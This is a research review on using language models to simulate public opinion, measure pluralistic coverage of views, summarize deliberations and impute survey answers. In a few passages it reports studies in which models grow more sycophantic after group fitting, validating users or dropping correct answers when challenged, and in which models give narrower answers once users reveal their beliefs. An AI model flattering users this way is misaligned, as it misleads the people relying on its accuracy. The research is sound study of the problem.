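People considering a silicon sample usually want one because they have no survey results, so they have nothing to compare it with. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks that need little or no human data. They tried the checks on nine models, which rated on a six-point scale how harmful various claims could be to particular groups of people. The models answered as men, as women, and as an average person.

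One check is whether a model's estimate of the average opinion is consistent with its estimates for each group. If it predicts that men rate a claim's harm at 2 on average and women rate it at 4, its predicted average for everyone must lie between 2 and 4.

A stricter test is whether one mix of men and women could explain all the averages. Suppose the model gives 2 for men, 4 for women and 3 for everyone on one claim, which implies that half the population is female. On another claim, it gives 1, 5 and 4, which implies that three quarters are. Each set is possible on its own, but the two can't describe the same population.

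The researchers tested 96 combinations of model, divisive topic and prompt wording. Only 12 were consistent with the average falling between the two groups on at least 80% of claims, and only 2 were consistent with this on at least 90%. In 19 combinations, a single mix of men and women could explain the averages.

The other check compares the simulated gap between men and women with what experts expect. The researchers expected no gap on obvious claims such as "A circle is round" and a clear gap on abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 put women's ratings 3.42 points above men's on abortion and 0.45 points above them on the obvious claims. GPT-4 showed almost no gap on either. GPT-5-mini showed a small but statistically clear gap on the obvious claims and none on abortion, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

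Training the models on a small number of human ratings, or including examples in the prompt, generally brought the gaps closer to expectations, but neither made the averages much more consistent.

These checks can rule out a simulation but can't show that one is accurate, because a model can be consistently wrong. The check on gaps also depends on accurate expectations. If the people running it overestimate how much men and women differ, they may approve a model that reproduces the same stereotype.

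### Errors by party and in rarer subgroups

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared models with a survey, the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The models simulated the survey's more than 17,000 respondents on 30 policy questions, such as whether to ban assault rifles or expand Medicare. The paper is an unfinished draft from January 2026. Its abstract mentions 18 models, but its tables list about 30.

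Claude 3 Haiku was the best model at predicting individual answers. It got 72% right, making about a third fewer errors than always predicting the majority opinion would. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest average error in estimating overall support, 8 percentage points, but it was off by 30 points on its worst question and misidentified which side had the majority on 5 of the 30 questions.

Errors were larger within each party than for all respondents together, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when the groups are combined. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 10 points for all respondents, 18 for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. In nearly all the models, the typical error was largest for Republicans. The models also relied heavily on party when predicting people's views, and used their other traits much less accurately.

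Sun and colleagues found the reverse with a version of the same GPT-3.5 model. Republicans were among the groups it matched best and Democrats among those it matched worst, especially on racial diversity. The two studies asked different questions and measured error differently. One measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalizes a simulation for leaving out an answer that people give, while the other, the difference in support, doesn't. Which party a model misrepresents more may therefore depend on the questions and the measure.

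The draft concludes that models do much worse for rare groups, such as Black Republicans. Its evidence on this is mixed and comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Group | Respondents | Average error in support | Majority on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29 points | 83% of questions |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27 points | 50% of questions |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 17 points | 90% of questions |
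| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 21 points | 90% of questions |

The model's average error was no larger for Black Republicans than for White Republicans. But it correctly predicted which side most Black Republicans were on for only half the questions, which is no better than chance, so a user couldn't rely on it to find out whether the group supports a policy.

Even the order of the traits in the prompt mattered. Shor and colleagues described 200 respondents to GPT-3.5 Turbo, listing their traits in 100 random orders without changing any of the information. Support for permitting abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41% depending on the order. The smallest range on any question was 6 percentage points.

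### Training on survey distributions

Defenders of simulation can reply that these failures come from using chatbots for a task they weren't trained for. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, make the best case for this by training models directly on how answers split within each group.

The SubPOP dataset has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 examples. Each example pairs a question and a group with the group's real distribution of answers. The training data covers 22 groups and comes from Pew polls that OpinionQA doesn't use. The researchers tested the models on about 500 questions from OpinionQA and 133 from the General Social Survey, which Pew doesn't run.

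In training, the model reads a description of the group and a question, and gives a probability to each answer. The training loss, which the model learns to reduce, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the group's real distribution:

sum over the answers of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the share of the group that gave an answer and *q* is the model's probability for it. The loss becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people gave. For a group that splits 80–20, a prediction of 99–1 has a loss of 0.43 and a prediction of 61–39 has a loss of 0.08. Both are off by 19 percentage points, but the one that gives the minority almost no probability has about five times the loss. Always giving the most common answer is therefore a very bad strategy under this loss, although it is the best one in Li, Li and Qiu's proof.

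The trained models did much better than the same models with persona prompts. The table gives their average Wasserstein distance from people's answers on OpinionQA:

| Model | Best prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

An even split over the options gives a distance of 0.178, and a fresh sample of the survey's respondents gives 0.031. Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32% to 46%, but these figures work out to 32% to 40%. Distances fell by a similar proportion on the General Social Survey, so the models hadn't merely learned the style of Pew's questions.

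Training improved the match for all 22 groups. For Llama-2-7B, it closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between the prompted model and the fresh sample of respondents. The researchers think the gains were similar across groups because each group had the same number of training examples. Groups missing from the training data gained nearly as much, averaging about 43%. People aged 65 or over were still the worst-matched age group after training, though their score improved from 0.195 to 0.115.

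A model could improve for every group by learning what survey answers usually look like. To test for this, researchers gave Llama-2-7B one education level in the prompt and compared its answers with those of people at another. People's answers differ more as their education levels get further apart, so if the model was using the label, its accuracy should have fallen in the same way. The trained model showed this pattern, even though its training data included only two of the six education levels. The model that was only prompted did not.

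The method needs a lot of survey data, and each addition helps less. A quarter of the dataset produced about three quarters of the improvement. The researchers estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07, which is still more than twice the fresh sample's distance. They also leave open whether the method works for combinations of traits, where Li, Li and Qiu found the largest inconsistencies.

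### Generating several views within a group

Many countries and questions have no suitable survey to train on. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to restore disagreement within groups without opinion data.

For each question and country, a language model picks whichever of education, religion and ethnicity seem relevant, to use alongside age and gender. The method forms every combination of these traits and removes the impossible or implausible ones. A model then writes a persona for each remaining group and several different views its members might hold. Another model predicts a distribution of answers from each view. The method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

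The researchers tested the method with four models on 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, and also reported results separately for the health and environment questions. Its predictions were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to people's answers than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses one model for each of several communities. Modular Pluralism is a fairly weak baseline. When Suh and colleagues tested it on OpinionQA, it got a group's most common answer wrong 56% of the time, and its distributions were further from people's than an even split across the answer options.

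A comparison with real subgroups gives better evidence that the extra views help. Wu and colleagues used individual survey records to work out how people with each combination of traits had answered, which was possible for 79% of the cases. The full method, which generates several views per group, had an average distance of 0.267 from the subgroups' real answers, compared with 0.381 for a version that generated only one. The full method also improved most on questions where no answer had more than 60% support, which were over half of the total.

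The method has no data on how common each view is, so it weights all the views in a group equally and may include the right opinions in the wrong proportions. If a model writes four views for a group and only 2% of members hold one of them, that view still gets a quarter of the weight. Averaging many predictions also tends to spread the answers out, which improves scores wherever people are divided. The paper shows that the method gives more probability to the less common answers people chose, but its main comparisons don't include an even split across the possible answers.

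Weighting the groups by their share of the population generally gave worse results than weighting them equally, because the predictions for larger groups were less accurate. The most accurate version of the method therefore doesn't represent a country as a mix of groups in their real proportions.

Training a model on real survey data can still work better than Demographic Pluralism if the model learns well from the data. On held-out questions, Mistral-7B trained on survey distributions had a distance of 0.217, compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism. Demographic Pluralism did better with the other three models.

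### Side effects of fitting a model to a group

A developer might want an assistant to share a group's outlook as well as predict its poll answers. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to do this also makes it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

One study used three methods to fit four small open models to 13 groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. The researchers turned OpinionQA questions into chat messages and wrote replies that argued for each answer. For each group, a reply counted as good if it gave the group's most common answer and bad otherwise. The first method trained the model to imitate the good replies. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it to make the good replies more likely relative to the bad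 ones. The third involved no training and only added a line to the prompt stating the user's group.

The test had two sides. On one side, the researchers measured how often the model favored the group's most common answer on new questions. Averaged over all models and groups, this rose from 40% to 41% with the prompt, 45% with imitation and 47% with DPO. The tiny effect of the prompt fits OpinionQA's weak results for steering. Every group gained from DPO on average, but some gained much more:

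| Group | Before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% |
| Women | 39% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 44% |

The gap between the parties roughly doubled. SubPOP's training produced much more even gains, but it used whole distributions and a different measure, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The researchers also measured sycophancy, using messages that didn't state the user's group. In some, the user asked a factual question and hinted at a wrong answer, or responded to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Others were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong. A separate model rated how much each reply validated the poster, accepted the poster's version of events, and avoided giving a clear opinion.

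Fitting a model to a group often made it more sycophantic in some ways and less in others. Models fitted to Democrats generally validated the Reddit posters more, but were less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user questioned it. Models fitted to Republicans generally validated the posters less. Because averaging over all the measures hid at least half of the change, Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting each measure separately for each group.

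Some of the change is probably not sycophancy. One author had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in the hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The model fitted to Democrats answered that he was not the bad guy and that the employer might have a staffing problem. The model fitted to Republicans cited workplace policies on time off. The most similar training question was whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. Most Democrats had said yes and most Republicans no. The models may have learned different attitudes to work and family, and applied them without information about the user's politics.

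The researchers trained each model only once and used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It is unclear how far the pattern holds for larger assistants.

### Whether better group averages help dissenters

Better estimates of a group's opinions help dissenters by showing readers that they exist. If a silicon sample shows 100% support for a policy that 20% of a group opposes, a politician may see no reason to consult the opponents. A model trained like SubPOP's is much less likely to miss that opposition.

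Fitting an assistant to a group can make it worse for members who don't share the group's most common views. Zhao and colleagues' method treats every answer except the most common one as a bad reply. If a group splits 55–45 on a question, the training pushes the model away from a view that nearly half the group holds. The researchers acknowledge that such a model represents the group's most common opinions and not its range. A dissenter who used it would get an assistant trained to reject their view while answering for their group.

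Even a perfect group distribution doesn't reveal who the dissenters are, as the earlier 100-person example showed, and using narrower groups helps only a little. In Li, Li and Qiu's data, someone who knew a person's sex, race, education and religion, and the actual most common answer among people who share all four, would predict that person's view correctly 56% of the time on abortion and 59% on immigration. Guessing the most popular answer in the whole survey would be right about 50% and 55% of the time. The 56% and 59% are somewhat too high, because many of the groups were so small that one person's answer could decide the group's most common answer.

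On abortion, at least 44% of people disagree with the most common answer in their own narrowly defined group. Even perfect estimates of these groups' opinions would not show which people disagree. To identify them, a system would need to know something else about each person, such as their answers to other questions.

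## Minority views in written answers and summaries

A written answer can state a minority view in terms its holders would accept, mention it only to dismiss it, or leave it out. For example, a summary of a debate about car-free streets might report that some disabled residents would lose their only way to reach a clinic. It might instead mention "some concerns about access", which leaves out who is affected and how.

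### Measuring which views a response covers

To measure coverage, researchers list the views that people hold on a question and check which of them a response represents. The score for a question is

coverage = (views on the list that the response represents) / (views on the list)

and a model's overall score is the average over all the questions.

Both steps involve judgment. A list with one entry for "opposes the policy" leaves out people's different reasons for opposing it, while a very detailed list makes good coverage almost impossible. Someone also has to decide whether a vague mention counts as covering a view.

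Wu and Bodhwani argue that tests of coverage should also check whether people really hold the views in the response. If residents hold four views about a street and a model lists those four plus four others that nobody holds, its coverage is perfect, but half of the views it lists are invented.

### Both sides in one answer

An early test used only two views per question. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base version of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with its post-trained chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions. Each version answered every question five times, and GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

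The base model mostly argued for one side, while the chat model mostly presented both. The chat model's five answers to a question were also more alike, and they were about 11 times as long, which left more room for a second side. Post-training had increased the variety within each answer but reduced it between answers. This helps people who hold one of the two views presented. People with a third view may be worse off, because if the model's usual answer omits their view, asking again is unlikely to bring it up.

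Lake and colleagues found little sign that the chat model had lost useful information. The base model's answers tended to be unhelpful when they contained something the chat model's did not. But GPT-4 also judged helpfulness, and it could have underrated unusual opinions. The main comparison covered one family of small models that is now several generations old.

### How much of the range newer models cover

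Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested newer models and let the people who hold each view decide whether a response represented it. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered 3 of 60 questions, so there were about 60 people per question. For each question, participants did three things:

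1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how far each one represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten other participants' statements.

The researchers used the votes to group people who tended to agree with one another. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups seem to reflect real differences. A response counts as covering a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented").

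The table gives some of the scores, adjusted for question difficulty. The weighted score counts each group in proportion to its size.

| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Covering only the largest group | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Counting a group if any of the eight models covers it | 0.69 | 0.77 |

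The typical answer satisfied about four groups in ten. Even combined, the eight models' answers left out almost a third of the groups. The models often failed to satisfy the majority too, since only DeepSeek V3 had a higher weighted score than an answer covering only the largest group on each question. Larger groups gave slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.25).

The unweighted scores depend heavily on very small groups. On gay conversion therapy, participants' votes divided them into 13 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 2 of them and o4-mini covered 5, for scores of 0.15 and 0.38. But Claude's 2 groups contained 82% of the participants and o4-mini's 5 contained 87%, a difference of about three people. Small groups are also easier to cover by chance, because a group's ratings must average at least 4 and a group of one needs only a single rating of 4.

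The rating question may also penalize balanced answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an AI judge predicting whether a user would feel that a whole response represents their view often rates a response that takes the user's side higher than one that presents several views. The paper's version of the test rewards a response for including the user's view among others.

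Poole-Dayan and colleagues used an AI judge of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate scores for three later models on the 15 most political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all 11 models. The older o4-mini scored higher than all three, at 0.36. These figures are rough, because the judge's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average. Simply averaging each person's ratings of the other models was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.70. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 0.33 using the judge's ratings but 0.23 using people's own. Still, these results show no sign that newer models reliably cover more views.

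A model that seems politically neutral doesn't necessarily cover more views either. Across seven of the models, the ones that users in another study found more neutral tended to have lower coverage. The correlation was moderate (−0.41), which is weak evidence with so few models, but a link is plausible because a bland, centrist answer can avoid offending anyone and still leave out most people's reasons. Unwillingness to argue for some positions could also lower coverage. Most of the models in the *POW* audit would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for ones that were economically right-wing and socially liberal.

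In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) broke Reddit comments into single claims and checked how many of them a model's answer covered. Answers covered fewer claims when the user's message revealed what the user believed, so people who mention their opinion may see fewer of the opinions that differ from it.

A set of answers can include nearly every view and still underrepresent the rare ones. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, had five models write reviews of 100 books and compared them with readers' reviews on Goodreads. They grouped sentences from 1,000 human reviews of each book by meaning, then sorted the sentences in other human reviews and in the models' reviews into the same groups. Some models covered nearly the full range of points readers made,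 but they raised the less common ones disproportionately rarely. A point counts as covered if it appears anywhere in the set, so someone who reads only one review will probably not see the less common points.

### Recognizing separate opinions in text

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers increasingly use models to judge coverage. This works only if the models can tell which opinions a text contains. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSPECTRA* with 762 short arguments for and against 100 claims from Kialo, a debating website. For each argument, they found related Reddit comments and had GPT-4o write five longer versions in a similar style. This gave them 3,810 passages whose opinions they already knew.

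They made 500 examples for each of three tasks. In one, a model reads several passages run together and counts the distinct opinions. In another, it matches a passage to the original argument. The third asks whether a mixed paragraph mostly supports or opposes the claim. Twelve models took the test, none of them newer than Qwen3:

| Task and measure | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Counting opinions, exactly right | 36% | 44% |
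| Counting opinions, average error | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Matching to the right argument | 85% | 91% |
| Matching to the right side of the debate | 95% | 94% |
| Judging which side a paragraph favors | 76% | 86% |

The best model differs from row to row. People did better than the models on three of these measures, but even they counted the opinions correctly less than half the time. Any coverage score depends partly on how one defines a separate opinion.

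When models miscounted the opinions in a paragraph, they usually counted too many. On 47 paragraphs that all 12 models got wrong, 72% of the answers were too high. One paragraph had eight passages but only four opinions, because four of the passages made the same point about schools enforcing conformity. A judge with this weakness could credit a response with several views when it only repeats one in different words.

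Models also had trouble with arguments that concede a point to the other side before opposing it. A writer might admit that legal cannabis carries health risks, then argue that legalization would reduce imprisonment and shrink the black market. Of the 34 paragraphs whose side every model misidentified, 20 had this structure. In a coverage test, a similar mistake could lead a judge to count a minority view as represented when the response mentions it only to dismiss it.

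PERSPECTRA tests how well models read opinions, so it doesn't show whether the models' own answers cover those opinions. GPT-4o wrote the test's passages, and real discussions may be messier.

### Summaries of public deliberations

Leaving a view out of a summary matters more when decision-makers read only the summary. Governments and citizens' assemblies sometimes collect thousands of written comments, which a language model can summarize in seconds. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests on a large scale whether such summaries treat minority opinions fairly.

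For each of ten questions, 300 people in the United States wrote down their opinions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. Five models summarized different-sized samples of these opinions, producing 750 summaries in all.

A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people judging each one. Each judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary reflected that opinion. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it, and compared it with a second summary. The model had not summarized the judges' own opinions, so these ratings show whether a summary represents people with similar views who did not take part.

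To test more summaries than people could read, the researchers trained a small language model on 80% of these judgments. This judge model takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts how that person would rate the summary. On the remaining judgments, its predictions correlated at about 0.5 with people's actual ratings of how well a summary represented them. That was better than the results from general-purpose models, but it still leaves a lot of room for error.

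The researchers then used the judge to score 18 models. Average scores over all four qualities ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving a model more opinions to summarize improved its scores until it had about 100, and adding more made little difference.

For the minority test, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether US tariff policy would have a positive or negative effect, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. Each model summarized all 1,000 opinions on each question, and the judge scored how well the summary represented each person. The researchers identified minorities in two ways.

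The first was self-report, in which participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes formed the minority, and those who said no or weren't sure formed the comparison group.

The second was automatic outlier detection. A program turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings were close together. It then grouped the tariff opinions by whether they were positive, negative or neutral, and the AI opinions into eight topics. Within each group, it calculated a local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around an opinion with how crowded it is around its 20 nearest neighbors. A factor of 1 means that both are equally crowded, and a factor of 2 means that the space around the neighbors is about twice as crowded. For tariffs, the researchers counted the 10% of opinions in each group with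 the highest factors as minority opinions.

The table shows how much lower the minority's scores were than everyone else's:

| How the researchers chose the minority | Tariffs | How AI has changed life |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Outlier detection (average) | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The minority scored lower for every model with self-report and for most models with outlier detection. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's small size doesn't explain the gaps. When the outlier test was run on all ten original questions, with 300 opinions each, the average gap was 0.036, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040 across models.

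These gaps are modest. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so a gap of 0.08 is about two thirds of a point and a gap of 0.03 is about a quarter of a point. But the average could be the same whether a summary represents every minority opinion slightly less well or represents most of them perfectly and leaves a few out.

The two methods also identified very different people. Fewer than 10% of the people selected by at least one method were selected by both. Many people who thought their opinion was unusual had expressed fairly common views, often with some uncertainty. The outliers included someone who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race and someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A summary may be better without the kombucha example.

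Neither group is a minority in the ordinary sense of people who give a less common answer. People who say they hold a minority view may be wrong about what others think. On tariffs, the outlier method identified unusual reasoning among people on the same side, so it could miss someone who took the less popular side for the usual reasons. People also didn't rate the summaries in this part of the study. If the judge tends to underestimate how well a summary represents hesitant or oddly worded opinions, some of the gap comes from that error, and comparing with random groups wouldn't reveal it.

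Researchers can check for omissions more directly when they know who the speakers are. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) extracts what a summary attributes to each speaker in a debate. This distinguishes politicians the summary leaves out from those whose positions it gets wrong.

### Group statements that protect minorities

Asking for a single statement that gets the highest average rating can leave out a minority's views entirely. If 70 people would rate a statement 5 out of 5 and the other 30 would rate it 1, its average is 3.8, which is higher than that of a compromise everyone would rate 3.5.

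Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces several statements instead of one. It uses a language model to write statements and predict how people would rate them, and a voting rule to decide which ones to keep. A simple version for 1,000 people and five statements works like this:

1. The model looks for a statement that 200 people would all rate as highly as possible. More exactly, it tries to maximize the lowest rating among the 200 people who like the statement best.
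2. Those 200 people get that statement as their representative and leave the pool.
3. The process repeats with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

This gives some protection to any 200 people who share a view. If there is a statement that all of them would rate 4 or higher, at least one of them will receive a statement they would rate 4 or higher. In the first round in which any of them receives a statement, all 200 are still in the pool, so the rule could choose their shared statement and give 200 people at least a 4. The rule therefore chooses a statement that everyone who receives it would rate at least 4, including at least one member of this group.

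In a larger minority of 300 people who share a view, fewer than 200 can get a statement they rate below 4, so more than 100 must get one they rate 4 or higher.

The protection depends on the number of statements. With five, a group must make up at least a fifth of the population to qualify. A 10% minority would need ten statements, and with only one statement, the rule protects no minority. The proof assumes that the model finds the best possible statement in each round and predicts everyone's ratings correctly. If it predicts a minority's ratings poorly, that minority may lose the protection.

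### Equal space and rare views

One objection to coverage measures is that they encourage the false balance that Sorensen and colleagues warned about. If an answer gives equal space to five positions, a position held by only 1% of people gets 20% of the space.

Weighting views by how common they are reduces this incentive, but a developer who used the weighted score alone would have little reason to include smaller groups. On gun control, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six views. One, that the government should make gun laws stricter to reduce violence, had the support of 61% of participants. An answer that represented only this view would have a coverage of 0.17 and a weighted coverage of 0.61. Adding a mixed position that 5% held would double the coverage but raise the weighted coverage only to 0.66.

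Stating how common each view is, as Sorensen and colleagues suggested, avoids this dilemma, but a model may get the figures wrong. Public peer reviews of the paper by Mundada and colleagues describe a test in which models ranked opinions by predicted Reddit upvotes. The reviewers concluded that the models predicted popularity poorly. Upvotes reflect Reddit users' tastes, but a model that misjudges those could also misjudge the public's views. A chatbot answering a general question would do better to cite a poll where one exists.

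Minority views are easier to represent in summaries of a deliberation because all the opinions are available to count. For example, a summary could report that 40 of 1,000 participants opposed a street closure because it would cut off access to a clinic, and then explain their reasoning in full. Readers would learn that few participants raised the objection and could still judge its merits. The count would cover only the participants, whose views may differ from those of the wider public.

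## How answers from a few people are used to predict everyone else's

Researchers use imputation to estimate the opinions of people who haven't given them. This means filling in a person's missing answers based on other people's answers and the traits they share. For example, a city that has surveyed 300 residents about car-free streets could impute the answers of 30,000 more.

### Who people are and what they have already said

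*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models predict a person's views from their traits and from their views on other questions. It uses data from Debate.org, a former website where people took sides on statements such as "Euthanasia should be legal." For each of 5,775 users, nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters tried to predict the most recent 20% of the user's stances. The prompt included the user's traits, their earlier stances, both, or neither. The researchers removed earlier statements that nearly repeated the one the model was being tested on.

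The table shows average macro F1 scores, which give equal weight to how well a model identifies agreement and disagreement. Random guessing scores about 50.

| Topic | No information | Traits | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
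| Entertainment | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |

Overall, traits and earlier stances helped about equally. Traits did slightly better on religion and politics, while earlier stances did better on sports and entertainment, where someone's age or income reveals little about their tastes.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the traits included each user's own description of their political and religious ideology. Someone who lists their religion as "atheist" has more or less answered the question of whether there is a god. Predictions based only on traits such as age, sex and income would probably have been less accurate on the topics where traits seemed most useful.

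More information didn't always help. Adding traits to earlier stances lowered the scores on sports and entertainment, and models mostly did worse when given more than 50 earlier stances. Even the best model, Phi-4, scored only 63.5 with both kinds of information. Malone and colleagues had no human predictions to compare this with, but an earlier study of the same website, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), did. It found that models predicted people's stances from their traits and basic beliefs about as well as humans could. The scores may therefore be low more because the task is hard than because the models are weak.

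### A graph of people, traits and answers

The models on Debate.org had no training on the users' answers. A system that learns from many people's answers can find out which views tend to go together. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation*, by Suh, Moon and Chang, does this with a graph, a set of points (called nodes) joined by links. Their method, GEMS, uses three kinds of node:

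- one for each person
- one for each trait, such as "Democrat" or "aged 30–49"
- one for each answer choice, such as "support" on a particular question

Links join each person to their traits and to the answers they have given. The version for OpinionQA has about 19,000 people, 48 traits, 1,103 answer choices and 695,000 answer links.

Each node has a vector, which is a list of numbers. All people start with the same vector, while the network learns starting vectors for traits and answer choices. The network then updates each node's vector by combining it with the vectors of linked nodes, a step called message passing. After several rounds, a person's vector reflects their traits and answers, and an answer's vector reflects the people who chose it.

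To predict a person's answer, the network calculates a score, *s*, for each choice by multiplying the matching numbers in the person's vector and the choice's vector and adding up the results. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(choice) = exp(*s*/τ) / (sum of exp(*s*/τ) over all the choices for that question)

The network learns τ, which controls how concentrated the probabilities are. In training, the researchers hide some of the answer links, and the network adjusts its parameters to make the hidden answers more probable. It doesn't use the text of the questions, but if people who choose one answer usually choose another as well, it can learn that connection from the links.

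Suppose Ana is a 35-year-old Catholic Democrat who has answered no questions. Her node links only to her traits, so message passing builds her vector entirely from theirs. Say the result is (1, 0.5), τ is 1, and the question is about car-free streets:

| Choice | Choice's vector | Ana's score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.4 | 67% |
| Expansion with exemptions | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 | 24% |
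| Keep the present rules | (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.6 | 9% |

If Ana then answers another question by saying she can't get to work without a car, she gains a link to that answer. Her vector might move to (−0.2, 0.9), which would change the three probabilities to 27%, 33% and 40%.

Until a person answers a question, the network gives her the same prediction as everyone else with her traits, so it will be wrong about the dissenters among them. The graph also has no nodes for combinations of traits, so the network has to predict the views of young Hindus from the separate nodes for young people and Hindus. Suh, Moon and Chang point out that researchers could add nodes for combinations, but few people would be linked to them.

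### How the graph compares with language models

The researchers compared GEMS with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts alone and with further training on the same survey data. The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly by the best version of each method:

| Prediction task | Method | OpinionQA | Twin-2K | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answers from people who gave some | Language model | 56.8 | 66.4 | 57.2 |
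| | GEMS | 57.0 | 66.6 | 57.9 |
| All answers from new people | Language model | 50.5 | 61.9 | 56.7 |
| | GEMS | 50.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Answers to new questions | Language model | 51.8 | 60.8 | 54.1 |
| | GEMS | 50.1 | 60.4 | 52.5 |

Twin-2K is a set of questions on psychology and economic preferences. In the grammar test, the task is to predict which answer a person would pick, whether or not it is correct. GEMS matched or slightly beat the trained language models on the first two tasks with about a thousandth of the parameters and a hundredth of the computing power. New questions have no links yet, so GEMS had to use a language model's representation of their wording, and it did slightly worse on them.

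Language models that relied on prompts alone did much worse, predicting at most 48% of missing OpinionQA answers correctly. The order of the traits can't affect GEMS, but it considerably changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's simulated answers in the study by Shor and colleagues.

These results also give better evidence that a person's earlier answers help predict their other answers. On OpinionQA, GEMS predicted 50.7% of answers correctly from traits alone, and 57.0% when it also had 40% of each person's answers. A language model trained only on traits scored almost the same on both tests, so they were about equally hard. The traits already included party and ideology, so a person's other answers evidently contain a good deal of information that those labels don't.

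For new people, the graph itself adds little. XGBoost, a standard statistical method that predicts each question separately from people's traits, got 50.2% right on OpinionQA, only half a point less than GEMS. When people have already answered some questions, GEMS has more information to use, and it beat XGBoost by about seven points.

GEMS and the best language model also made mostly the same mistakes. They both predicted the same 53% of the missing OpinionQA answers correctly and the same 40% incorrectly, and only one of them was right on the remaining 7%. A better method might recover some of that 40%, but much of it probably depends on things the survey didn't cover. People with the same trait often had vectors that were far apart, which is another sign of how much opinion varies within groups.

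### Choosing which question to ask next

GEMS works with whatever answers are available, but a pollster can often decide what to ask next. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing questions for one person at a time. The method trains a language model on many people's sequences of questions and answers so that it can predict a new person's later answers from earlier ones. It then uses the model to find the question that should most reduce the model's uncertainty.

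The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each answer. It is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. The expected information gain from asking question *x* is

EIG(*x*) = (entropy of the target answers now) − (average entropy after hearing the answer to *x*)

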